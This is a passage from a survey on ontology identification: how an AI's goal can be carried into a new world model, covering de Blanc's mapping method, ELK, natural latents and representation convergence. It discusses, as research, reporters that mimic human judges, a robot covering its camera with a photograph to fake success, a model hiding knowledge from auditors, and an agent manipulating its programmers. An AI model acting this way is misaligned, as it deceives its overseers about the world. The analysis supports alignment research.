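The proposal depends mostly on the matching step. The specification in the example would fail if the environment had two hidden variables or none. Hibbard leaves the matching algorithms to research on recognising people and objects, and expects designers to make valid assumptions about the physical world. But a set of diamond pictures might also match glass. Arbital considers defining diamond as the cause of such pictures, but notes that the cause could be the light that reached the camera, the stone, the pressure that formed the stone or the laws of physics.

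The example is also easy because the model consists of a few readable rules. The same search would be much harder in one of AIXI's programs or in V-JEPA's latent state. Arbital suggests limiting the agent to hypotheses in a format that a utility function can read, such as networks of causes and effects, but that is still general enough to describe any environment. It warns that the simplest model in such a format might simulate some other program, and the diamonds would then again be represented in a form that nobody can read.

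Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), acknowledges that errors in the model cause errors in a goal computed from it. It recommends that the agent recompute its utility function as its model improves. Recomputing would let the goal reflect better knowledge, but each new search could also match the wrong thing.

A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the diamond example is misleading. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition straight into a model of the world, which the commenter considers a dead end even for diamonds. If an agent instead learned what "programmer" refers to from its perceptions, it could use the same learning process to find the programmers again under a new theory of physics. This seems a fair criticism of AIXI-atomic as a picture of how anyone would build an AI system. But the learning process would then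 have to pick out the programmers themselves and not, say, whatever makes their voices come out of a loudspeaker. The commenter agrees that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

### Shifts that need no new physics

A household robot's representation of the ball may change every time somebody updates its software, even though the robot is unlikely to discover new physics. According to Arbital, the ontology identification problem will probably appear long before an agent makes such a discovery, because the agent will first find a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. An agent with limited computing power also has to use several levels of description. It might represent an aeroplane by its wings when it calculates lift and by its atoms when it considers corrosion, and it may change which level it uses for each task.

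According to the tutorial, only agents with fixed representations, or with goals about their own sense data, would avoid the problem altogether. In LeCun's proposal, the cost module is fixed, but the latent state it scores is learned.

In 2016, Pärnpuu wrote that the problem was not yet practical, because programmers stayed in control and could step in by hand. But some recent agents revise their own ontologies as they go. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. The agent infers what types of object there are and prioritizes exploring where its ontology seems wrong. It also treats the goal as unknown and keeps a list of candidates. That is reasonable in a puzzle, where the environment determines what counts as success. The robot would get no such feedback about whether two halves of a ball in a box are good enough.

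The agent in *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) builds a symbolic world model and sets itself practice problems. The instructions for these problems allow only goals that use predicates already declared in the model, so each goal is readable when it is written. But suppose an engineer has written a goal with the predicate "inside", and the agent later replaces that predicate with two more useful ones, "below the rim" and "touching the base". A ball resting on top of other toys in the box meets only one condition, so somebody has to decide whether it still counts as inside.

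Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is really several problems of different difficulty. Many shifts change only the level of detail, as when a model describes water first as molecules and then as hydrogen and oxygen atoms. The thesis sorts these shifts by how the two levels relate:

- Sometimes a bridge law, a rule that equates a category in one model with a category in the other, connects the levels. Physicists can explain heat by the motion of molecules in this way, so a goal about temperature could carry over.
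- Sometimes one category corresponds to many different arrangements at the other level. Different patterns of brain activity can all be pain, for example, and different combinations of genes can produce blue eyes. A rule that covers the known arrangements may miss the next one.
- Sometimes the two theories divide up the world so differently that no rule connects their terms. Pärnpuu's example is the change from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's, where "mass" keeps its name but not its meaning. The thesis considers this the hardest case, because the agent would have to understand both theories.

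The thesis contains no experiments, and Pärnpuu says that real cases often mix these types. Still, the distinction suggests that the diamond maximizer's problem is partly easy. The step from atoms to nuclei comes close to having a bridge law, since "six protons" picks out exactly the atoms that chemists already called carbon. The question about carbon-14 arises because the new model also allows a narrower rule, and physics does not determine which of the two rules the goal should use.

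A ball made of particles is of the second type. Countless arrangements of particles count as a ball in a box, including dented and chipped balls. An engineer who knows the new format in advance can write a test that covers most of them. But nobody can write that test in advance for a latent state that the next training run will produce, so either somebody has to identify the ball again after every update or the system needs a way to transfer the goal automatically.

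## Can a goal be translated into a new ontology?

De Blanc's paper on ontological crises proposes a way to transfer a goal automatically. The method works only for very small models, but these are small enough that a person can check by hand what the translation does to a goal.

### A map between two models

The method applies to finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the state may change, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the resulting state. Each action x has a matrix Tˣ, in which each column gives the probabilities of the next states from one starting state. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

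Suppose the agent has a utility function U₀ for its old model but now believes a new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. A new state then gets the value of the old state it maps to:

U₁ = U₀ φ

If the map sends one new state to several old states with different probabilities, the new state's value is the average of the old states' values, weighted by those probabilities.

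De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models are isomorphic, meaning identical except for the names, φ should match them up exactly, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should come close to doing so. To measure this, de Blanc adds a map φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse, and chooses both maps to minimize

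Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀ φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns, and the sums run over all actions. The products apply from right to left, so φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of action x there, and translates the result back. The terms with T are small when translating there and back gives nearly the same prediction as using one model directly. The terms with A are small when the two models predict the same sensor readings.

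### Four places become five

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. Its sensor reads "left end", "right end" or "neither". In the old model, the matrix for moving right is:

| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **To 1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
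| **To 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **To 4** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows of A₀ are (1, 0, 0, 0) for "left end", (0, 1, 1, 0) for "neither" and (0, 0, 0, 1) for "right end".

The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The new matrices follow the same pattern with an extra place in the middle, so the "neither" row of A₁ is (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

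| φ | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 2** | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| **Old 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| **Old 4** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

and this φ⁻¹:

| φ⁻¹ | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New 1** | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| **New 2** | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| **New 3** | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
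| **New 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| **New 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so U₀ is (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying U₀ by φ gives the last row of φ, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent walks to the new right end, as most people would expect.

The sensor readings rule out another, barely plausible answer that de Blanc mentions, in which the agent stops one step short of the end because that is still the fourth place from the left. If φ sent new place 5 to old place 3, the old model would give the reading "right end" a probability of 0 there. The new model gives it a probability of 1, so the divergence would be infinite.

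The translation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent is in new place 3 and moves right. φ translates its position into old place 2 or 3, with about equal probability, and the old model moves it to old place 3 or 4. Translating the result back gives new place 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or 36%, although the agent is certain to end up there. New place 5 gets about 50%. Even without a move, translating new place 3 into the old ontology and back returns new place 3 with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than the probability of getting either neighbouring place, although De Blanc notes that such a round trip nearly recovers the original state.

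### A goal with two readings

If the old goal had been to stand in the second place, U₀ would be (0, 1, 0, 0), and the new utility function would be

(0, 1, 0, 0) φ = (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0)

The agent would still prefer the second place, but it would now also value the third. It would choose the third place for certain over a 40% chance of the second (with nothing otherwise), because 0.503 is more than 0.4.

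The place second from the left in the old corridor was also third from the right, but in the new corridor these are two different places. The old utility function doesn't record which description the programmer had in mind, so this can't be recovered using only that function and the two models. The figure of 0.503 is in effect a decision about how much the third place is worth, and it came from a search for a good fit between the models. It isn't a probability, since the agent knows where it is standing. In the same way, a ball resting on the rim of the box might get half the value of a ball inside it, without anyone having decided that it should.

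### Where the method stops working

De Blanc presents the method as a starting point. The search found several local optima, solutions that no small change improves, and even the best of them may not be the true minimum. The corridor looks the same from either end, but φ⁻¹ is asymmetric. It sends a little of old place 2 to the left end and none of old place 3 to the right end.

The method is also impractical for large models. LeWorldModel describes a frame with 192 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) possible states, and φ would need a column for each. De Blanc leaves continuous models, different time steps and new sensors to later work. If engineers give the robot a different camera, its new readings don't correspond to the old ones, so the terms with A can't compare them.

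A more basic problem is that a map can fit well and still attach the goal to the wrong state (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, 2021). Suppose the robot's old model has two states, "ball in box" and "ball out of box". The new model adds a third, in which the ball is gone but a photograph over the camera lens shows it in the box. If the picture never changes, the camera readings are exactly what the old model predicts for "ball in box". The best-fitting map therefore sends the photograph state to "ball in box", and the translated utility function is (1, 0, 1), which assigns the photograph state the same utility as "ball in box".

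### Training a reporter

In their report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano and colleagues seek a way to train an AI system to answer questions about what its world model contains, including facts that no camera shows. They call this eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond, with machinery too complicated for people to operate. A network called the predictor takes the camera images so far and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. But a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video that looks just as good. To predict that video accurately, the predictor must presumably represent the swap or the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

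The proposal is to attach a second network, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, hoping it will also answer correctly in situations they can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what is at every point in the room, the direct translator can check whether any point inside the box contains the ball. It does what de Blanc wanted φ to do, which is to take a state in one ontology and return the matching state in another. The human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

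| Situation | Direct translator: is the ball in the box? | Human simulator: is the ball in the box? |
|---|---|---|
| The ball is in the open box, in plain view | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody visibly takes the ball out | No | No |
| The ball is gone, and a photograph over the lens shows it in the box | No | Yes |

People can reliably label the situations in the first two rows, and the reporters agree on them, so both fit the training data perfectly. If people mislabel some situations, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. A robot rewarded for the human simulator's "yes" would again have an incentive to cover its lens.

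### Attempts to tell them apart

Most of the report is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a world where it would fail. One proposal is to have people secretly tamper with the camera and then label the videos themselves. These labels would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that reasons as well as any human could, from everything humans know, would still get the labels right. It would fail only later, when the AI system tampers in a way that relies on physics nobody knows.

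The builder can also penalize complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a human's whole model of the world, while the direct translator only has to find one fact in the predictor. However, the translator may have to become more complex as the predictor's model grows larger and stranger, while the human's model stays the same size. For a large enough predictor, the human simulator could be simpler than the translator.

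A more promising idea is to look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose an innocent-looking action often leads to camera tampering, for reasons that only the predictor's model captures. The model gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who considers the two explanations equally likely would split those cases evenly. The human simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. A trainer could penalize this kind of gap, although a reporter might learn to hide it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether hiding it would take more computation than answering honestly.

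They want a method that works in every case they can imagine, and none of their proposals does. Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at perhaps 50%. A method fails this standard even if the case that breaks it is unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### How ELK differs from the older problem

Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with identifying the problem, but describe how ELK differs from that work. Earlier researchers often asked how to translate borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. ELK covers only questions with a clear answer, such as whether the ball is still in the box when the picture of it is fake. Earlier researchers also imagined an agent that changes its ontology as it learns and then has to reconnect its goal to the new one. In ELK, the problem is how to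 get a network trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its error, to report what it represents.

The last difference is that ELK also covers predictors that don't contain anything like an orderly world model. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case in which the predictor has such a model and the task is to match its variables to human concepts. They were unsure whether this case made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

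Leaving out borderline cases makes the problem easier to state, but a goal may still depend on them. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, raises a related question. Suppose a system could learn a complete translation from a small set of factual answers, and the translation required an understanding of human values. Where would the system have got the information about values? In the corridor example, it could not have come from the two models. So a reporter that answers every clear question correctly may still have no basis for deciding whether a ball on the rim counts as in the box.

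Christiano and colleagues think clear questions may be enough anyway. They suggest that people use the answers to judge whether they will be safe and well over the next day, and leave harder questions about value to their future selves, who can do the same. This would also allow for changes in people's own ontologies. But they acknowledge that a reporter limited to clear questions would not detect subtle manipulation of those future selves.

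### Experiments on language models

Most experiments on latent knowledge use language models, which are much easier to question than a video predictor. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes 2024 work on "quirky" language models. In that work, linear probes, which are in effect very simple reporters, recovered correct answers from the models' internal activity even when the models' outputs were wrong.

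But a probe may be too simple for the cases that worry Christiano and colleagues, where a human concept corresponds to a complicated function of the network's internal state. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, and *Probing the Latent World* (2026) notes that such a probe can succeed even on representations with no useful structure.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested whether access to a model's internal state helps an auditor uncover knowledge the model denies having. In one case, researchers trained a model to write replies that fit a female user but to deny knowing the user's gender. Methods that read the internal state consistently helped, but less than a text-only method in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. The text-only method is useful for auditing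 a language model, but it can't be applied to a video predictor such as V-JEPA, which doesn't generate text.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a model on flawed human feedback without teaching it the flaws. Their method adds a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they describe an evaluator better than any in the training data and test whether the model behaves accordingly.

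In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. If the answer was wrong, the model got a reward of 1 for rejecting it and s for accepting it, where s represented how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so a model that didn't know s had no incentive to learn to disagree with the user. A model that received a label describing the evaluator could learn to reject wrong answers when s was below 1.

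Harris and colleagues then tested the models with a label for s = 0, which they had never used in training:

| Training | False agreement with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures are averages over nine runs. With correct labels, the method worked well in six of them, but in the other three the model kept agreeing as it had before.

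In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing and labelled the slant of each text. When they then asked for unbiased writing, the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The same model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

A model that can extrapolate to a better evaluator may be less likely to become a human simulator. However, the researchers could easily find the right answer to every addition problem, whereas nobody can check the answers in the difficult cases of ELK. A model might also extrapolate to a slightly better human judge and still be wrong about tampering that no human could detect.

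None of these experiments attached a reporter to a learned model of a physical scene. Even a perfect direct translator can't report a fact that the predictor doesn't contain, and V-JEPA 2's predictor retained little information about the ball after the box closed.

### Asking the programmers

When a goal has several possible translations, the agent could ask its programmers what they meant. Arbital recommends this over pursuing a weighted mixture of the translations, especially if they call for different plans. De Blanc's value of 0.503 amounts to such a mixture. An agent told to stand in the second place could ask whether that meant second from the left or third from the right, because those are now different places.

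Current AI assistants can learn to ask useful questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited 667 answers that a simulated user gave to a trained assistant. On average, each answer revealed 1.06 details missing from the original request. The user volunteered only 1% of these details and gave the rest because the assistant had asked about them or their topic. In 15% of the answers, the user had no preference. Similarly, a programmer may never have thought about a ball on the rim, and would then have to make a new decision about the goal when asked.

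Unlike the assistant, which always knows where to send its questions, an agent whose ontology changes may not know whom to ask, because "programmer" is one of the terms it has to rebind. If it identifies the programmers by the keyboard their answers come from, it could type the answers itself. Arbital suggests giving the agent a description to search for in its model, such as "the agents that caused its code to exist". This description could still work after the agent's model of physics changes, as long as the new model represents causes and agents. But it could also match the company that paid for the code, or an AI coding tool that wrote part of it.

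As a further safeguard, Arbital proposes that the agent treat the boundaries of its goal's categories as a historical fact that it can't influence. Otherwise the agent might push the programmers towards whichever definition is easiest to satisfy.

The objection is strongest for an agent that revises its whole model of the world without supervision. An earlier reply was that the agent could find its programmers again the same way it first learned about them. For ordinary software updates, engineers can also keep the line of communication working. Arbital accepts that programmers might avoid the problem in practice if they can read each change to the representation quickly enough, or if most changes leave certain levels of it intact.

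Asking the programmers also works only if the agent translates the facts correctly. If it describes the photograph over the lens as "the ball is in the box", the programmers will have no reason to object. They can decide what "in the box" should mean, but they still need something like a direct translator to learn what has happened.

### Whose ontology should the goal use?

Designers could keep both the goal and the predictions in the human ontology. People could then read the goal and check each plan in their own terms, but the system would lose the benefit of its better world model. Suppose the ball is steel and a plan switches on a magnet under the floor. If the human model doesn't include magnetism, it predicts that the ball will stay in the box, and the plan looks harmless.

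Translating the human goal into the AI's ontology lets the system use its own predictions. But the translation has to be right for nearly every state the system can reach, because a planner searches for whatever scores highest. A translation that is right for 999,999 states out of a million may still fail if the remaining state scores well and is easy to bring about.

An AI could also skip the translation and learn human values directly in its own ontology, by observing what people do and inferring which goals would explain it. But people act on their own picture of the world. Suppose somebody moves the ball to a cupboard while its owner is out of the room, and the owner comes back and looks behind the screen. A system that has tracked the ball, and assumes that the owner has too, might conclude that the owner's goal was to look behind the screen. To avoid this mistake, it has to model what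 the owner believes, so it still needs the human ontology.

Lang and Forré (2025) develop a theory of how to do this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. They propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the evaluators believed had happened.

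For the robot and its box, suppose that b is 1 if the ball is in the box and p is 1 if a photograph covers the lens. The person's values have the form

value = R_b × b + R_p × p

and the system has to infer the two weights. A photograph fools the person, who gives a rating of 1. The true state is b = 0 and p = 1, so a system that applied the rating to the true state would set R_p to 1 and learn to value photographs. But the person believed that b = 1 and p = 0. Applying the rating to this belief gives R_b = 1 and leaves R_p open.

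If the person later recognizes a clumsily placed photograph, with no ball in the box, and gives a rating of 0, then R_p must be 0. The system can then infer that the undetected photograph was worth nothing, even though the person approved of it. Lang and Forré call a model of the person's beliefs "complete" when the ratings determine the value of everything that can happen.

The AI system's features will usually differ from the person's. Lang and Forré prove that the system can still infer the right values if its version of the belief model is complete and each of the person's features is a weighted sum of the system's features, with the same weights for what the person believes and for what is true. The weights only have to exist, so nobody has to find them. An engineer could therefore leave the latent state unlabelled and still recover what the person values.

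A richer set of features makes it more likely that suitable weights exist, but it can also leave more possibilities for the ratings to rule out. A built-in prior can help narrow these possibilities. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand presses a button on a small grid, and the evaluator can't see the whole scene. The ratings determine the evaluator's values, but only if the system assumes that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change those values.

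The theory still requires a good account of what the person believes after watching each video, expressed in the system's own features. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to provide one, but they haven't tested this. They also leave open whether a person's concepts would be simple weighted sums of a real system's features.

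## Do different learners arrive at the same concepts?

A goal would be much easier to translate if people and AI systems formed the same concepts on their own. If every good world model contained something corresponding to the ball and something corresponding to the box, the robot's goal would always have something to refer to, however much the rest of the model changed.

Good predictions alone don't guarantee that different learners have the same concepts. In 1975, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed theories that agree about everything anyone could observe but differ completely in what they contain. Suppose one robot's model contains a ball that still exists when it is behind a screen. Another robot's model contains only visible things, so the ball stops existing when it goes out of view, and a rule creates a new one in the right place as soon as the camera can see that place again.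 Both robots predict exactly the same images. But if the ball is in a box and the lid closes, the second model contains no ball, so an instruction to keep the ball in the box seems to have nothing to refer to.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure, despite Quine's problem, that its concepts have counterparts in another agent's model. They note that people's concepts seem to match in practice. A small child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so the child must have a short list of likely meanings before hearing it.

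### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These could be two small regions of the gas in a container, some distance apart. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. The theory makes two assumptions. The first is that Alice and Bob make equal predictions about X₁ and X₂. The second, called mediation, is that each agent's latent explains the whole connection, so that anyone who knows the latent learns nothing more about one part from the other:

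P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Alice's latent is "natural" if it also meets a condition called redundancy, which requires that each part alone be enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Measuring either region gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

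The main theorem is that a latent that mediates between the parts determines anything that is redundant across them. Suppose both conditions hold exactly, with Bob's latent mediating and Alice's redundant. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But those two quantities are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's, so anyone who knows his latent can compute hers.

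Natural latents are therefore enough to guarantee translation. Bob may never have heard of temperature, but if his latent explains the connection between the two regions of gas, it determines the temperature.

Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob's latent could be X₁ or X₂ itself. X₁ is a mediator, since someone who already knows all of X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂, and X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. If Alice wants a latent that she can compute from whichever mediator Bob uses, it has to be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents' latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information in different forms.

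Alice needs only the redundancy condition to translate a goal, because the argument doesn't depend on her latent satisfying mediation. Suppose X₁ is a video of the lid closing and X₂ is a video of it opening again, with nothing able to get in or out in between. Each video reveals whether the ball was in the closed box. Any model that fully explains the connection between the videos must therefore determine this fact, including the model that represents only visible objects. Its rule for creating a new ball needs a record of whether one should appear when the lid opens, and an engineer could attach the goal to that record.

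### A thousand coin flips

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure errors in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the second batch will usually have the same median as the first. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch still has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

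A rough calculation gives almost the same figure. The median is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to 1 bit, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem limits how uncertain the median can be for somebody who knows the bias:

error ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

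Without any information, the uncertainty about the median is about 1 bit, so knowing the bias removes at least 88% of it. But the median isn't a natural latent. Even if we know that heads won, we don't know by how much, and the margin in one batch still helps predict the other.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's assumption that both models make the same predictions is demanding for an ontology shift, because people usually replace a model to get better predictions. When the new model does predict better, the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. The agents also have to agree on how to divide their observations into parts. V-JEPA 2's predictor fails the mediation condition. It mostly lost track of the ball once a box closed, so its latent state doesn't explain why a ball is there when the box opens, and the theorem guarantees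 nothing about a goal attached to that state.

Natural latents also don't always exist. Suppose two cameras each take one blurry picture of the box, and each picture is wrong 10% of the time about whether the ball is inside. The pictures are correlated, but neither shows for certain whether the ball is there. The only quantity that can be determined with certainty from either picture alone is a constant, and a constant can't explain the correlation. Taking more pictures can help, just as more coin flips do. If the errors are independent, a thousand pictures from each camera leave almost no doubt about whether the ball is inside.

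Even when Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it doesn't give a way to find one, and the translation could be too complicated for anyone to find. De Blanc's method does search for a map between two models. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

The theory doesn't show that what people value is a natural latent. A wish that someone has never mentioned or acted on may leave a trace only in that person's brain, and so fail the redundancy condition. The theory also doesn't settle borderline cases, such as a ball on the rim, because every reading of "in the box" that can be checked in both videos has a translation.

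*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that the answer depends on the kind of concept. It argues that a more advanced AI system will probably keep everyday concepts such as "dog" or "table" once it has learned them, because the features people use may predict what people call a dog as well as any others could. It argues that concepts in physics and mathematics will probably diverge, since humans have replaced their own many times, and that AI systems will probably invent concepts for particular activities, as people invented "pawn" for chess. The essay reports no experiments, but other researchers have tested examples of all three kinds.

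### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of ideal forms.

Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, the researchers found the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists of neighbours overlapped:

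score = average of (number of shared neighbours / 10)

More capable language models scored higher, but the scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues also reported a weaker trend in centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the whole pattern of similarities between samples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such measures can rise without real convergence. Larger models describe each input with more numbers, which increases chance similarity. They also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a close match by chance.

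To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured how high the similarity rose by chance. If s is the real score and τ is a level that shuffled data rarely exceed, then

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

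Koepke and colleagues question even the evidence from shared neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, two networks may share a nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. With 15 million samples, the overlap score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For a picture of a car, a vision network's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently.

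The dispute isn't settled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies disagree partly because some tests are stricter than others. Comparing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than comparing ten out of 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the fall. They also found that the correction for picking the best pair of layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with the size of the language model. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared trees that connect all the samples using links with the shortest possible total length. In the pairs of models that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the links shared by both trees joined a sample to its nearest neighbour, so this measure adds little to the evidence from neighbours.

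Models can also be similar for reasons other than learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must come largely from their shared design. Trained models may also be similar because they learned the same accidental patterns. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this possibility as an objection to treating convergence as evidence of a single underlying reality.

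These results are moderately encouraging for a goal about balls in general, since "ball" is a broad category. They are less encouraging for a goal that depends on whether a ball is inside the box or on the rim, because Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models organize that sort of detail differently.

### Models that predict the same world

Most of these comparisons involve networks that classify, describe or match things. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared models that predict the results of actions in the same simulated environments, which is closer to Alice and Bob's situation. They replaced DINO-WM's frozen image encoder with several others and trained the same type of predictor on top of each.

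Over ten passes through the training data, predictors using two other transformer encoders, SigLIP and MAE, generally came to share more neighbours with a reference predictor that used DINOv2. A predictor using ResNet, an older type of image network, did not. After the first pass, the predictors usually shared fewer neighbours than their encoders did, and the overlap then often rose with training, so the similarity didn't simply carry over from the encoders.

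Li, Ma and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small networks to convert between them. These converters are a learned counterpart of de Blanc's map. In a simple maze, the combined models reached their targets in 72–90% of attempts. In a harder environment with a wall, combinations of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded 62–64% of the time, compared with 86–90% for the original models. When MAE supplied the first half, success fell to 0–2%. MAE's own predictor was also weaker in this environment, and they suggest that a converter can't supply information that the first half lacks.

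An engineer might use a similar converter to reuse a "ball in box" probe on a new model. But the researchers trained and tested the converters on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that they would work in an unfamiliar situation. Even between the two best models, conversion lost some useful information in the harder environment.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the fact that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet, m₁ and m₂, and on the distance r between them:

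F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network would take the same step. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law, which it should have found if the network had learned Newton's mechanics. One of the formulas was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found the right law every time.

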